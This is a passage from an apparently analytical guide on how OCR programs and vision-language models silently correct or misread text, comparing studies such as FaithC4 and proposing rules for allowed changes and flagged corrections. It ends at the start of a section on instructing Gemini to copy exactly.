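Liang and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of the model's accuracy in compressed modes is "linguistic hallucination". Accuracy did fall from about 90% to 20% without linguistic support, but the 20% comes from the Tiny setting alone, which shrinks a whole page to 512 by 512 pixels. At Base, the model still read 62% of the random text. Tiny also has fewer pixels and fewer tokens than Base, so the comparison can't show which reduction lowered accuracy.

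Random letters are also harder because they hold far more information than the same number of characters of English, and the encoder has to fit it into the same 64 tokens. This difficulty has little to do with hallucination. A reader who has made out "alread" in an English sentence hardly needs to see the last letter, but in the random text the next letter could be any capital or small letter.

The 20% also doesn't measure how often the model replaces rare text with likely text. In the paper's sample of its output on random letters, the model wrote "E'vuol" for "EYuoV", which isn't a plausible word. The swapped and shuffled pages are better evidence of substitution, but their scores don't separate corrections from other errors.

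PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional program, scored 94.4% on ordinary text and 89.5% on random letters, so the random letters were legible on the page. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a general-purpose VLM, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%. The larger of two versions of MonkeyOCR, which Liang and colleagues also class as a model that goes straight from image to text, fell less, from 97.4% to 80.0%. Models of broadly the same kind therefore vary a great deal in how much they depend on familiar language. The study used dense prose, and Liang and colleagues note that they did not extensively test formulas, code or tables, in which words are harder to predict anyway.

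### Ancient Greek with its letters scrambled

Most models handle English best. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested whether models also guess when reading Ancient Greek, which is rare in training data. They compared five VLMs with two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and a version of Kraken trained on Ancient Greek editions.

On 90 scanned pages, overall accuracy didn't distinguish vision-language models (VLMs) from traditional programs. Kraken, a traditional program, and LightOnOCR-1B, a small VLM, both had a median character error rate of 4.1%. But when a VLM got the letters of a word wrong, the result was a real Greek word 27% of the time, compared with 17% for Kraken and 21% for Tesseract. The paper describes the VLMs' wrong words as fluent, but that is true of only about a quarter of them.

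With scans alone, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model had guessed a wrong word or misread it, so they also made images of altered text. One test shuffled the words within each sentence. The other moved letters around within each sentence but kept the word lengths, which produced nonsense. In both tests, the correct answer was the altered text as it appeared in the image. The table gives character error rates for the most severe version of each test, ignoring spaces and accents. The unaltered pages differed slightly between the tests, so Qwen3-VL-2B has two baselines.

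| System | Unaltered text | Words shuffled | Letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Tesseract | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5% | 6% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 2% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 13–14% | 18% | 82% |

Shuffling the words did little harm, presumably because each word was still a familiar string. Scrambling the letters harmed every VLM much more than it did either traditional program. The VLMs therefore seem to rely more on which letters form a Greek word than on which word comes next.

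This test doesn't prove that the models repaired the text. Once letters have moved from one word to another, there is often no obvious original to restore. A model might also do badly because it was trained on few such sequences, as Karamolegkou and colleagues note. The altered pages were computer renderings on varied backgrounds, such as aged paper, and only partly imitate real scans. The largest model tested had eight billion parameters.

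To separate guessing from misreading, they ran three of the models again on the real scans, with and without the image. They fed each model its own transcript and calculated, for every token it had written, how much the image had raised that token's probability:

image gain = log P(token | image, prompt, text so far) − log P(token | prompt, text so far)

A gain near zero means that the model would have given the token about the same probability without the page. That is harmless when the token is right, as with "butter" after "peanut", but suspicious when it is wrong. The researchers compared the median gain for slips that kept the base letters but changed an accent or similar detail with the median gain for substitutions that produced a different word.

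| Model | Greek, slight slip | Greek, different word | Arabic, slight slip | Arabic, different word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.40 | 0.17 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

In Greek, the image had very little influence on the wrong words olmOCR wrote. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.17 means the image made a token only about 1.2 times as likely. The two Qwen models show no such drop. Karamolegkou and colleagues conclude that only olmOCR shows clear signs of the prior overriding the image, while the Qwen models stay "image-engaged" even when wrong. They treat this as a finding about Greek because the same split did not appear in Arabic. The finding rests on one OCR-specialized model and a modest statistical result (p = 0.031 when they compared errors within the same page). Their attempts to strengthen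 the image's influence during decoding had mixed results.

The finding about olmOCR is easier to interpret than the finding about Qwen, because a high gain doesn't rule out substitution by the prior. In the register example, suppose that without the image the model gives "Michaela" a probability of 0.002 and "Michaella" 0.00001, the same ratio of 200 to 1. The blurred image rules out every other name and favours "Michaella" by 50 to 1, so the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. The image has made "Michaela" 400 times as likely, a gain of about 6, because the two names share nearly all their letters. The model has used the image, but it still favours "Michaela" over "Michaella" because of the prior.

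The image made the printed name "Michaella" 20,000 times as likely, 50 times the increase for "Michaela", so it favoured the spelling that the model did not write. The Greek study calculated this increase, or gain, only for the tokens that each model wrote. Calculating it for the printed words as well would show how often the Qwen models replaced a word that the image had favoured.

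## Choosing a reading system: how often each kind rewrites

Traditional OCR hardly ever corrects a misspelling, and neither do some vision-language models (VLMs). In a 2026 test of 15 systems, one general-purpose VLM corrected none of the scrambled words and another corrected about one in twenty. A buyer therefore can't predict much about a particular model's behavior from its type. In the same test, misspellings also made most of the VLMs misread correctly spelled words elsewhere on the page.

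### Fifteen systems on altered pages

Lee and colleagues at Amazon built a test called FaithC4 from 1,455 passages of web text, 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They turned each passage into a clean page image in 9-point type, then made further versions of every page with about 5% of the characters wrong. One version scrambles the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Another replaces whole words with random letters ("xkpmewqi"), and another substitutes letters of similar shape ("stsndord"). The Chinese pages have no scrambled version. Scrambling altered about 44 of the 599 words on an average English page.

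This table gives the English results. The middle column shows the largest increase in word error rate (WER), in percentage points, from any of the three alterations. The last column is an estimate calculated from two sets of figures in the paper.

| System | WER on clean pages | Largest increase on altered pages | Scrambled words corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional OCR** | | | |
| docTR | 0.55% | 0.45 | 0% |
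| Tesseract | 0.31% | 0.72 | 0% |
| **OCR-specialized VLMs** | | | |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 0.16% | 0.84 | 0.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 0.14% | 1.40 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 3.04% | 2.47 | 0.8% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 1.48% | 3.19 | 0.3% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.25% | 3.42 | 2.8% |
| **General-purpose VLMs** | | | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.34% | 0.23 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.46% | 1.65 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.40% | 1.98 | 0.8% |
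| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.22% | 2.29 | 0.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.67% | 2.44 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.30% | 3.31 | 1.2% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 0.87% | 3.44 | 2.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.38% | 6.90 | 4.8% |

Lee and colleagues rank traditional OCR as the most faithful, OCR-specialized VLMs next and general-purpose VLMs as the least faithful. They attribute this order to the strength of each system's language prior. The order holds on average for English, but the tiers overlap a good deal. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, had a smaller increase than either traditional program, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for documents, had a larger increase than six of the eight general-purpose models.

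The paper also says that the order holds in Chinese and Korean, but its figures support this only weakly. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate fell slightly on the altered Chinese pages, while Tesseract's rose. Random syllables on the Korean pages added 3.6 points to Tesseract's error rate, more than to any VLM's. Even if Tesseract never corrected misspellings, it would be of little use to a buyer with Korean documents, because it got 40% of Korean words wrong on clean pages, against 4% for olmOCR. docTR doesn't read Chinese or Korean.

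These scores leave out pages where a model failed completely, for example by repeating a phrase endlessly. Such failures were rare in English, but Gemma4-E2B failed in 30% of its attempts at Chinese pages and PaddleOCR-VL in 14% of its attempts at Korean ones. In an office, failures that frequent would matter more than a point or two of word error.

### Why the published percentages look so high

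The paper's own rewriting figures, which reach 58.63% for olmOCR, are far higher than those in the last column. They are shares of each model's errors, although the text describes them as shares of the altered words. The researchers sorted the model's wrong words into four groups: the original word, something close to the printed string, something further from it, and something unrelated. The four groups add up to 100%, and none of them covers words the model copied correctly.

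Qwen3.5-4B has a published figure of 27.35%. It got 3.00% of the scrambled words wrong, so the share of scrambled words that it turned back into the original is

0.2735 × 3.00% ≈ 0.82%

That is about 8 words in every 1,000. Reading 27.35% as the share of altered words would overestimate the rate more than thirtyfold. The order of the models changes too. LightOnOCR has the second-highest published figure, 53.69%, although it corrected only about 1% of the scrambled words. Its published figure is high mainly because it makes few errors of other kinds. An earlier version of the study by Lee, Mohta and colleagues, also in circulation, covered seven models and 1,706 documents, so its numbers should not be combined with these.

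Models probably rewrite ordinary typing mistakes more often than the table shows. People are far more likely to type "standrad" than "sdanartd", and "standrad" gives a model a much more obvious word to replace it with. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a technical report on another OCR-specialized VLM, describes a test that comes closer to real typos. CHAOS-Bench changes one character in two or three words on each page, then counts how many of the altered words appear in the transcript. An altered word that is missing from the transcript wasn't necessarily corrected, though.

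### Errors in the rest of the page

On a clean page, Qwen3.5-4B gets about 2 of the 599 words wrong. On a scrambled page, it gets about 12 of the 555 unaltered words wrong. It also makes one or two errors among the 44 scrambled words, including about one correction every three pages. Most of the extra word error in FaithC4 therefore comes from misreading unaltered words, not from correcting misspellings.

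Scrambling raised the error rate on untouched words about sixfold for Qwen3.5-4B, sevenfold for Qwen3-VL-4B and ninefold for olmOCR, but only by about a fifth for docTR and Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B made equally few errors on clean pages, so a test on clean pages would not have shown this difference.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the corrections and the damage have a common cause, since models that do more of one tend to do more of the other. That is plausible, but they didn't classify the errors on untouched words, so it isn't clear what went wrong. They also didn't test pages with only a few mistakes. A business letter rarely has 44 misspelled words, but a page of dialect or seventeenth-century spelling could easily have that many unfamiliar ones.

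### Inside one model

To find out where corrections arise, the researchers looked inside Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 36 layers. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to name it. The model gave the original word for 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of those with lookalike letters. It never did so for random letters, which don't resemble any particular word.

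The model's internal state was almost the same for an altered page as for the clean one up to layer 12. The two states then diverged, most of all when the highlighted word was random letters. At several layers the model also gave the altered word more attention than the original, so it hadn't simply skipped the misspelling. When the word was scrambled, it got about twice as much attention at layers 4 and 32.

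Nearly all the corrections happened when the two states stayed close together. The researchers sorted the scrambled words into quarters by how similar the states were in the last layer, and 19 of the 20 corrections fell in the most similar quarter. The paper gives the correction rate for that quarter as 4.66%, but that figure seems to be 19 divided by all 409 words. The rate within the quarter is about 19%.

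Lee and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that this similarity determines whether the model corrects a word. The last layer's output determines what the model writes next, so if the model is about to write "standard" for both pages, the two states will be similar for that reason alone. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's experiment with false handwritten equations gives better evidence about causes. They blocked seven models' access to the numbers before the equals sign while the models wrote the result. The share of readings that the models changed into true equations fell from 1.1–7.3% to 0.2–2.7%, so those numbers were evidently causing many of the corrections.

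In FaithC4, short words were the most likely to change. Qwen3-VL-4B corrected 8 to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. The paper describes this as a clean cutoff, but 20 corrections are weak evidence for one. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite with misspelled signs, where models corrected 14% of words with four or five characters and 45% of those with ten or more.

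The results probably differ because the two tests damage words differently. Scrambling moves most of the letters inside a word, so a long word no longer looks much like the original. The signs had small changes, as in "dolphiin", which leave most of a long word intact. If so, the risk of a rewrite depends on how much of the familiar word survives, and a system is more likely to correct a slip like "accomodation" than a badly garbled word.

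### Telling a model not to correct

Lee and colleagues repeated part of the English test on two models, using a longer prompt to warn them that the page might contain typos or scrambled words and tell them to copy everything without fixing it. Scrambling added 2.04 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate without the warning and 1.07 with it. Qwen3.5-4B improved less, from an increase of 1.48 points to 1.04. Both models had larger increases in the main test, so these numbers are comparable only with each other.

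Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66% with the warning. Lee and colleagues think that expecting errors made the model more conservative. But when they kept the warning and switched on the model's reasoning mode, it wrote no reasoning and its error rate on clean pages returned to 0.29%, so the rise may have been chance. The experiment also counted errors of every kind, so it can't show how many misspellings the warning preserved.

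### Product codes on real documents

FaithC4's pages are artificial, so the researchers also ran a test on 150 real PDF documents about product compliance. The task was to list the ten-character codes, such as B0CNSR37BD, that Amazon uses to identify products. Some models listed the codes directly from the page images. In other systems, an OCR program first transcribed the page, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then picked the codes out of the text. The score, F1, combines the share of listed codes that were right with the share of real codes that the system found.

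| Reader | How it worked | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Two steps | 99.1% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Two steps | 98.4% |
| docTR | Two steps | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Directly from the image | 93.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Two steps | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | Two steps | 91.9% |
| Tesseract | Two steps | 86.4% |
| Gemma4-E2B | Directly from the image | 77.6% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Two steps | 74.5% |
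| Gemma4-E4B | Directly from the image | 68.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Directly from the image | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Directly from the image | 35.3% |

The two-step systems did better overall, but the comparison favours them. In those systems Claude, a much stronger model, found the codes, while the small models that worked directly had to both read the page and find the codes. Giving Claude the page images as well would have been fairer.

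The comparison among the two-step systems is more reliable, because Claude did the second step for all of them. Only the OCR program differed, and scores ranged from 74.5% to 99.1%. The two best, MinerU and LightOnOCR, are both OCR-specialized VLMs, so a buyer who needs exact codes doesn't have to avoid language models. Most of the mistakes were presumably misreadings, because a code has no usual spelling that a model could change it to.

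### Newer and larger models

Most of the models in FaithC4 are small, and newer versions of several have since come out. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 in versions from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The largest made fewer than half as many errors on clean pages as the smallest, but scrambling added 1.44 points to its error rate, compared with 0.97 points for the 2-billion-parameter version.

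Newer commercial models still correct text. GPT-5.5 returned the usual spelling for 19% of the misspelled signs, down from 30% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 12% and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 9%. Reasoning didn't reduce correction in Qwen3-VL. The versions that write out their reasoning corrected 38% of the signs at 8 billion parameters and 44% at 32 billion, compared with 19% and 28% for the ordinary versions. At the largest size there was no difference. It seems sensible to leave reasoning off for transcription unless a test on the buyer's own pages favours it.

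When Cheng and colleagues cropped each picture to the word and a small margin, GPT-5.2's rewriting rate fell from 30% to 6%, a bigger improvement than the newer version brought. Cropping also enlarged some of the words, which may have helped.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama had still newer models read 300 false equations three times each. GPT-6 Luna turned the equation into a true one in 3.4% of its readings, Claude Opus 5.5 in 1.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 1.1%. Ten openly available models ranged from 0.9% to 8.0%. A misread digit can make an equation true by luck, so the researchers used each model's usual confusions to estimate how often that would happen. Luna produced 31 true equations, compared with 4 expected by chance. Opus produced 11, compared with 1.6 expected, and Sol produced 10, compared with 2.9 expected. Sol's 10 were too few to rule out chance by the study's standard.

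Sol copied 94% of true equations exactly but only 86% of false ones. Corrections account for about one point of that eight-point gap, so false equations, like scrambled pages, also caused other reading errors. Four programs built for handwritten mathematics, with no large-scale language training, made corrections in only 3 of 1,600 readings.

Rewriting is harder to judge in ordinary handwriting, because nobody plants the errors. *WildHandBench* (2026), a test on handwritten documents, attributes 63 to 79% of the models' errors to language priors, and 49% of the errors made by people. According to Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, the benchmark attributes an error to the prior when a language model assigns the wrong text a higher probability than the right text. That ignores the possibility that the letters looked alike. The same objection applies to the figure for people, so the gap between the two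 figures is more informative than either one, though people who copy handwriting evidently guess a good deal too.

### Two ways of misreading old books

A library with eighteenth-century books has to choose between systems that make different kinds of errors. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compares TrOCR with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM. TrOCR also generates text step by step, but it is much smaller and was trained specifically for OCR. The researchers trained both further on images of single lines from old books, keeping the original spelling and the long s in the reference text. They then tested both on about 10,000 lines from other books.

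| | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| TrOCR | 1.05% | 3.89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.60% | 2.48% |

Qwen was more accurate than TrOCR on every kind of scan, with the largest lead on poor black-and-white images. But it modernised some spellings, such as "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ", even after training on text that kept the old forms. It also changed "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced", and "Groans of the Britains" to "Gentleman of the Britains". TrOCR stayed closer to the shapes on the page, writing "Celteze" for "Celtæ". When it lost its place in a line, the errors tended to spread, as when "lords of, see Lords" became "jects of, see hards".

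The difference between the two systems is smaller in the totals than these examples suggest. Many of each system's errors were real words, and after the researchers allowed for the long s, the two modernised text about equally often overall. TrOCR also made some fluent mistakes, such as "his incapable to fulfil" for "his inequality to fulfil".

Vesalainen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's lower error rate may outweigh its tendency to modernise, even for scholarly editions. Whether it does depends on how many errors the proofreader catches. In 10,000 words, TrOCR would get about 389 wrong and Qwen about 248. A proofreader who catches 70% of TrOCR's errors leaves 117, and would have to catch only 53% of Qwen's to leave as few. Nobody has measured whether proofreaders catch that many when the errors read as smoothly as "merely enforced", but a library could test this with a few dozen pages.

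Training on similar material can matter more than the type of system. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested systems on printed Arabic books, and a version of the traditional program Kraken trained on such books had a median character error rate of 3.1%. Tesseract, the other traditional program, had 24.6%, worse than all five VLMs. Scrambling the letters still harmed every VLM more than it harmed either traditional program, as it had in Greek. The VLMs also sometimes repeated text, added formatting codes or put Latin letters into Arabic lines, which neither traditional program did, but these errors are easy to spot.

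### When correction is the job

VLMs correct text that they should copy, so they might suit someone who wants it corrected. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* tested this with ReViCo, a collection of real pictures of Chinese and English text, some with misspellings. Each model was prompted to list every misspelled word with its correction.

GPT-4o did best overall at the word level, but only 59% of its proposed corrections were right, and it found and fixed 30% of the mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 25% of the mistakes, and 34% of its proposed corrections were right. On a smaller set of 50 pictures with mistakes, people fully corrected 41 and GPT-4o 16. Some mistakes are hard because they are real words, such as "tongues" for "tongs" on a bakery sign.

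These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. But the result is consistent with *When Low CER is Not Enough*, in which one model fixed some Spanish misspellings and copied others. A buyer who accepts silent correction to get clean text may end up with a copy that is neither faithful nor properly corrected.

The larger models did better when they wrote out all the text before listing corrections. Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-72B to work in this order raised its F1 score for corrected words from 33% to 45%. The user also gets a transcript and a separate list of proposed changes. However, the model may correct a word while transcribing it, and that change won't appear in the list.

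### Matching the system to the work

The type of system is a reasonable place to start, because it suggests which errors to look for. But the figures above vary so much within each type that the final choice should depend on testing the exact model on the buyer's own kind of document.

| Type of system | Typical error | How visible it is | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR, ready-made | Confuses similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m"; does badly on scripts and typefaces it wasn't trained for | Often easy to see in words, hard to see in numbers | Exact copies of clean modern print |
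| Recogniser trained on similar material | Confuses letters; TrOCR sometimes garbles part of a line | Mostly easy to see, though some errors are real words | Large collections in one script or period; scholarly editions |
| OCR-specialized VLM | Varies by model: some correct misspellings or damage nearby words, others do so rarely | Corrections are hard to see without the page; endless repetition is obvious | Large volumes of pages with tables and complex layouts; codes, if the model passes a test |
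| General-purpose VLM | Replaces unusual words, names and sums with likely ones | Very hard to see without the page | Difficult handwriting; text for searching or casual reading; exact copies only if the model passes a test |
| OCR followed by a language model | Passes on misreadings from the first step, or changes the text in the second | Traceable if the system keeps the first transcript | Extracting codes, dates and totals; proposing corrections for a person to approve |

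## Stating which changes are allowed, and whether models comply

A buyer who has chosen a reading system still has to tell the supplier what the system may change. "Accurate" is too vague, because one supplier could use it for a transcript that keeps the misspelling "Recieved" and another for one that corrects it to "Received". A useful specification gives a rule for each kind of change. Models follow such rules fairly well but not perfectly. In a test on a 317-page report, telling Gemini to copy exactly cut the number of words it altered from four to at most two, out of about 70,000.

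### How editors mark their changes

Editors of old texts usually choose between two kinds of edition. A diplomatic edition reproduces the document as closely as type allows, including its spelling, abbreviations and mistakes, and often its line breaks. A normalized edition regularizes some of these for modern readers, following rules the editor explains in an introduction. A printed book usually has room for only one version, but a digital file can hold both.

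The usual method comes from the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a consortium that maintains a standard set of tags for scholarly texts. A tag called `choice` wraps two versions of the same word. Inside it, `sic` holds an apparent error and `corr` its correction, `orig` holds an old spelling and `reg` the modern one, or `abbr` holds an abbreviation and `expan` the full form. The hinge invoice might look like this:

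```
<choice><sic>Recieved</sic><corr>Received</corr></choice>
12 brass hinges @ 4.50
<choice><abbr>ea.</abbr><expan>each</expan></choice>, total 45.00
```

A program can take the first version of each pair to get the printed line, or the second to get a cleaner one. A guide from Queen Mary University of London (2017) applies the method to a Latin manuscript in which a scribe wrote "manus" as "man" plus a sign for the ending. Another tag, `ex`, marks only the letters "us", so readers can see which letters the editor added.

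Before choosing a tag, an editor has to decide whether an odd spelling is a mistake. *Errors in the original*, a guide from the Women Writers Project's collection of early texts by women, recommends judging spellings in older books by sound. "Queane" sounds like "queen", so it is a period spelling, but "ihside" for "inside" is a printer's error. In modern-spelling texts, typically from the mid-18th century on, the guide treats irregular spellings as errors unless a historical dictionary or the text itself supports them. "Recieved" would be acceptable in a letter from 1650 but a mistake on a modern invoice. A library that scans books from several centuries therefore needs more than one spelling rule.

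Two other tags deal with text that is hard to read or missing. Editors put `unclear` around words that they can't read with confidence, and `supplied` around words that they have added because the original lacks them or has become illegible. Reading models need this distinction badly, since they normally write a guess at a smudge in the same plain text as everything else. With these tags, the sugar entry in the Albany daybook could read:

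```
14 <supplied>lb</supplied> 5 <supplied>oz</supplied>
```

The tags show that the editor added the units. The `facs` attribute, described in TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources*, can also link any piece of the transcript to its place on the page image.

FromThePage calls the `choice` mechanism "pretty hokey", partly because editors also use it for alternative readings of an unclear word. A program that extracts the modern text therefore has to check what each `choice` contains instead of always picking the second item.

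The mismatched total on the invoice is also hard to mark. TEI lets an editor use `sic` alone to flag a mistake without correcting it. But putting it around 45.00 would imply that the total is the wrong number, when the clerk may have mistyped the quantity or the price. A note on the whole line would be safer.

Most offices can do without TEI, but they need to record why two readings differ, as TEI encoders do, because a misspelling, an old spelling, an abbreviation and a smudge call for different rules.

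### Which changes to allow

The table below suggests rules for two buyers. One is an archive that keeps its scans, a faithful transcript and a separate layer of suggestions. The other is a library that converts printed books into e-books for people who use braille or a screen reader. "Allowed" means the system may make the change throughout, because the specification declares it. "Allowed if marked" means the system must keep the printed form beside the new one.

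| Change | Archive | Accessible e-book |
|---|---|---|
| Rejoining words hyphenated at the end of a line | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing layout, such as removing page headers or merging columns | Allowed if marked | Allowed |
| Expanding abbreviations | Allowed if marked | Allowed if marked |
| Correcting spelling | Allowed if marked | Forbidden |
| Correcting grammar | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Correcting names | Allowed if marked | Forbidden |
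| Correcting numbers other than totals | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Correcting totals | Allowed if marked | Forbidden |
| Anything else, including punctuation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The e-book has the stricter rules for words, even though its readers probably care less about exact spelling than historians do. One reason is that an e-book normally has only one text, so corrections must be either marked in mid-sentence, which is tiresome to listen to, or made without telling the reader. The library is also copying somebody else's book. A publisher can fix a misprint in all its editions at once, but a library that fixes it only in the accessible copy gives blind readers a different book from everyone else's.

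The archive's rules mostly depend on what helps people search. A suggested spelling beside "Tompson" helps someone tracing the Thompsons. Grammar corrections would add clutter for little gain, since few people will search for letters by verb tense, and the writer's grammar may be evidence of how they spoke.

A suggested correction to a total is worth recording because a reader can check it against the other figures on the page. Most single numbers can't be checked this way. For example, nothing on the hinge invoice shows whether a buyer who ordered 12 hinges meant to order 21. A clinic would need a different rule for such numbers, because querying an unlikely dose is well worth the time.

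Even rejoining hyphenated words needs a rule for doubtful cases. If one line ends in "re-" and the next begins with "sign", the word could be "resign" or "re-sign", which mean roughly opposite things when a footballer does them. The specification could require the system to keep the hyphen whenever both forms are real words.

The table should come with a few written instructions. The most important is to follow the visible page, because many PDFs also contain a hidden layer of text that may disagree with it. The buyer should also list the languages in the documents and choose a symbol for illegible characters, so that the system can mark them instead of guessing.

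### A record of each suggested correction

Square brackets are fine for a person reading a transcript, but a payment program that meets "45.00 [54.00?]" may fail or take the wrong number. It's safer to leave the transcript alone and put suggestions in separate records. Each needs three fields:

```
{
  "text_as_printed": "total 45.00",
  "suggested_reading": "total 54.00",
  "reason": "12 x 4.50 = 54.00; quantity or price could be wrong instead"
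}
```

The payment program would read only the transcript, which still gives the total as 45.00. A clerk would see the record next to the scan and decide whether to phone the supplier.

The first field has to match the transcript exactly, which a simple program can check. If a record lists "Recieved" but the transcript has "Received", the model has made the correction in both places, and the transcript is wrong. The check won't catch a model that corrects a word without recording it.

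The second field can be empty or hold more than one reading. If a model can't determine whether a doctor wrote hydralazine or hydroxyzine, it should list both. If it detects an error but can't identify a correction, it should be allowed to leave the field blank, because it will probably guess if the format requires an answer.

A good reason for a change points to evidence the clerk can check, such as the multiplication above or another page that spells the same name differently. "Probably a typo" is not much use. But even a detailed reason isn't proof, as Gemini's note on the supposedly crossed-out "transmitted" showed.

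### What models should do when nobody has said

Most people who upload a page don't specify which changes are allowed, so the model's default behaviour matters. Companies that make general-purpose models publish documents describing how they want them to behave, and the most relevant rule is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Under "Avoid overstepping", OpenAI writes that a model asked to transform a text should change only what the user asked it to change. Its examples are translating, adding annotations and changing the format. Transcription isn't listed, but it is similar enough that the rule plausibly covers it.

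OpenAI illustrates the rule with a short program that finds the smallest number in a list. The program starts by assuming the minimum is 0, so it gives the wrong answer for a list of positive numbers. A developer asks the model to add labels showing what type of data each variable holds, and to output only the code. According to OpenAI, the model should add the labels and leave the bug in place. If a user asks for the same thing in a chat, the model should still leave the bug but mention it below the code.

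For the hinge invoice, this means copying 45.00 in both cases and pointing out the discrepancy only in the chat. That is a sensible default, but an accounts department that asks for only the text has also told the model not to mention a wrong total. If the department wants queries, it has to provide somewhere to put them, as the three-field record does.

OpenAI also wants its models to consider the intent behind a request, and somebody who photographs their own rough draft may well want clean text. But the rule about unrequested changes has what OpenAI calls "user" authority, so a user can override it only explicitly, not through hints from the context. This is still arguable, because OpenAI also tells models in the same passage to address implied intent "reasonably".

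When the user's intent remains unclear, OpenAI recommends that the model make a safe guess and state its assumption. Copying the errors is the safer guess, since a user who sees the misspellings can still ask for a corrected version.

OpenAI's honesty rule says that a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. OpenAI also expects models to be open about actions that a reasonable user would find surprising. A model that knowingly changed 45.00 to 54.00 without mentioning it would break the honesty rule.

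Many silent corrections probably aren't deliberate, however. A model that writes "problem" for "prbolem" may never have detected the misspelling, and no honesty rule can make it disclose a change it missed. The rule works better when the model can tell that a page is hard to read. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the drug's name. Answering that it looks like ibuprofen is a violation.

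These rules come from the October 2025 edition, which OpenAI has since revised twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits, among other things. None of them is about transforming text, but both revisions also included small edits that the notes don't list. Anyone citing the rule in a contract should check the current wording.

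Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a new version combines broad guidance for its Claude models with a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic says the constitution covers how Claude should balance being helpful to Anthropic, businesses that build on its models, and end users. Anthropic may also give Claude more detailed guidelines on particular subjects, and its examples include medical advice and tool integrations but not transcription. A business that builds a document reader on Claude would do better to write its own rule about copying than to rely on a general one about helpfulness.

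Published rules also describe what a company intends its models to do, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), who work at OpenAI, describe tests that measure how well models follow these rules. The rules also cover topics such as politics and privacy, so a model's overall score would be a poor measure of how well it leaves a text unchanged.

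### A reference text full of errors

The best evidence on whether an instruction works for long documents comes from the DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* The consortium, which develops standards for accessible books, wanted to know whether AI tools could convert PDFs without editing the text. It chose the 317-page final report of the Canadian inquiry into the April 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. The report has footnotes, tables, and many names in English, French and Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous language of the region.

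The PDF already had a text layer, so DAISY exported it with Adobe's Acrobat Pro and used the export as the reference. It then had Gemini Flash 3.5 convert the same PDF. A program matched paragraphs of at least 100 characters between the two versions and compared them word by word. This gave 1,404 pairs, containing about 70,000 words. DAISY left out tables because different tools build them differently.

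Gemini's text differed from the reference in 3.34% of words. DAISY's staff checked the differences against the printed pages and found that most of the errors were in the reference. If they had all been Gemini's, the error rate would have been poor for a clean modern document.

The text layer kept about 478 end-of-line hyphens, as in "estab-lished". It had lowercase letters in about 175 places where the page had a capital V, I or X, producing "COvID-19" and "SUv". It also ran some words together, as in "MassCasualtyCommission", and cut "hall" to "hal". A second program, MuPDF, extracted the same faults, so Acrobat hadn't caused them. Gemini had read the pages correctly.

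However, these categories total about 660 faults, while 3.34% of 70,000 words is more than 2,300. DAISY doesn't break down the rest. The comparison program may have produced some of them, since DAISY mentions discarding false differences where the program had aligned the texts badly. The missing figures don't affect the conclusion about Gemini, because DAISY checked each remaining candidate by hand.

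Besides affecting scoring, the faulty layer causes errors when a screen reader reads the PDF aloud. Blind people hear "hal" and "MassCasualtyCommission" where sighted people see a clean page. A tool that copies the hidden text exactly will repeat these mistakes, so for this document, a model that reads the image can be more faithful to the page than software that doesn't interpret anything.

### Telling Gemini to copy exactly

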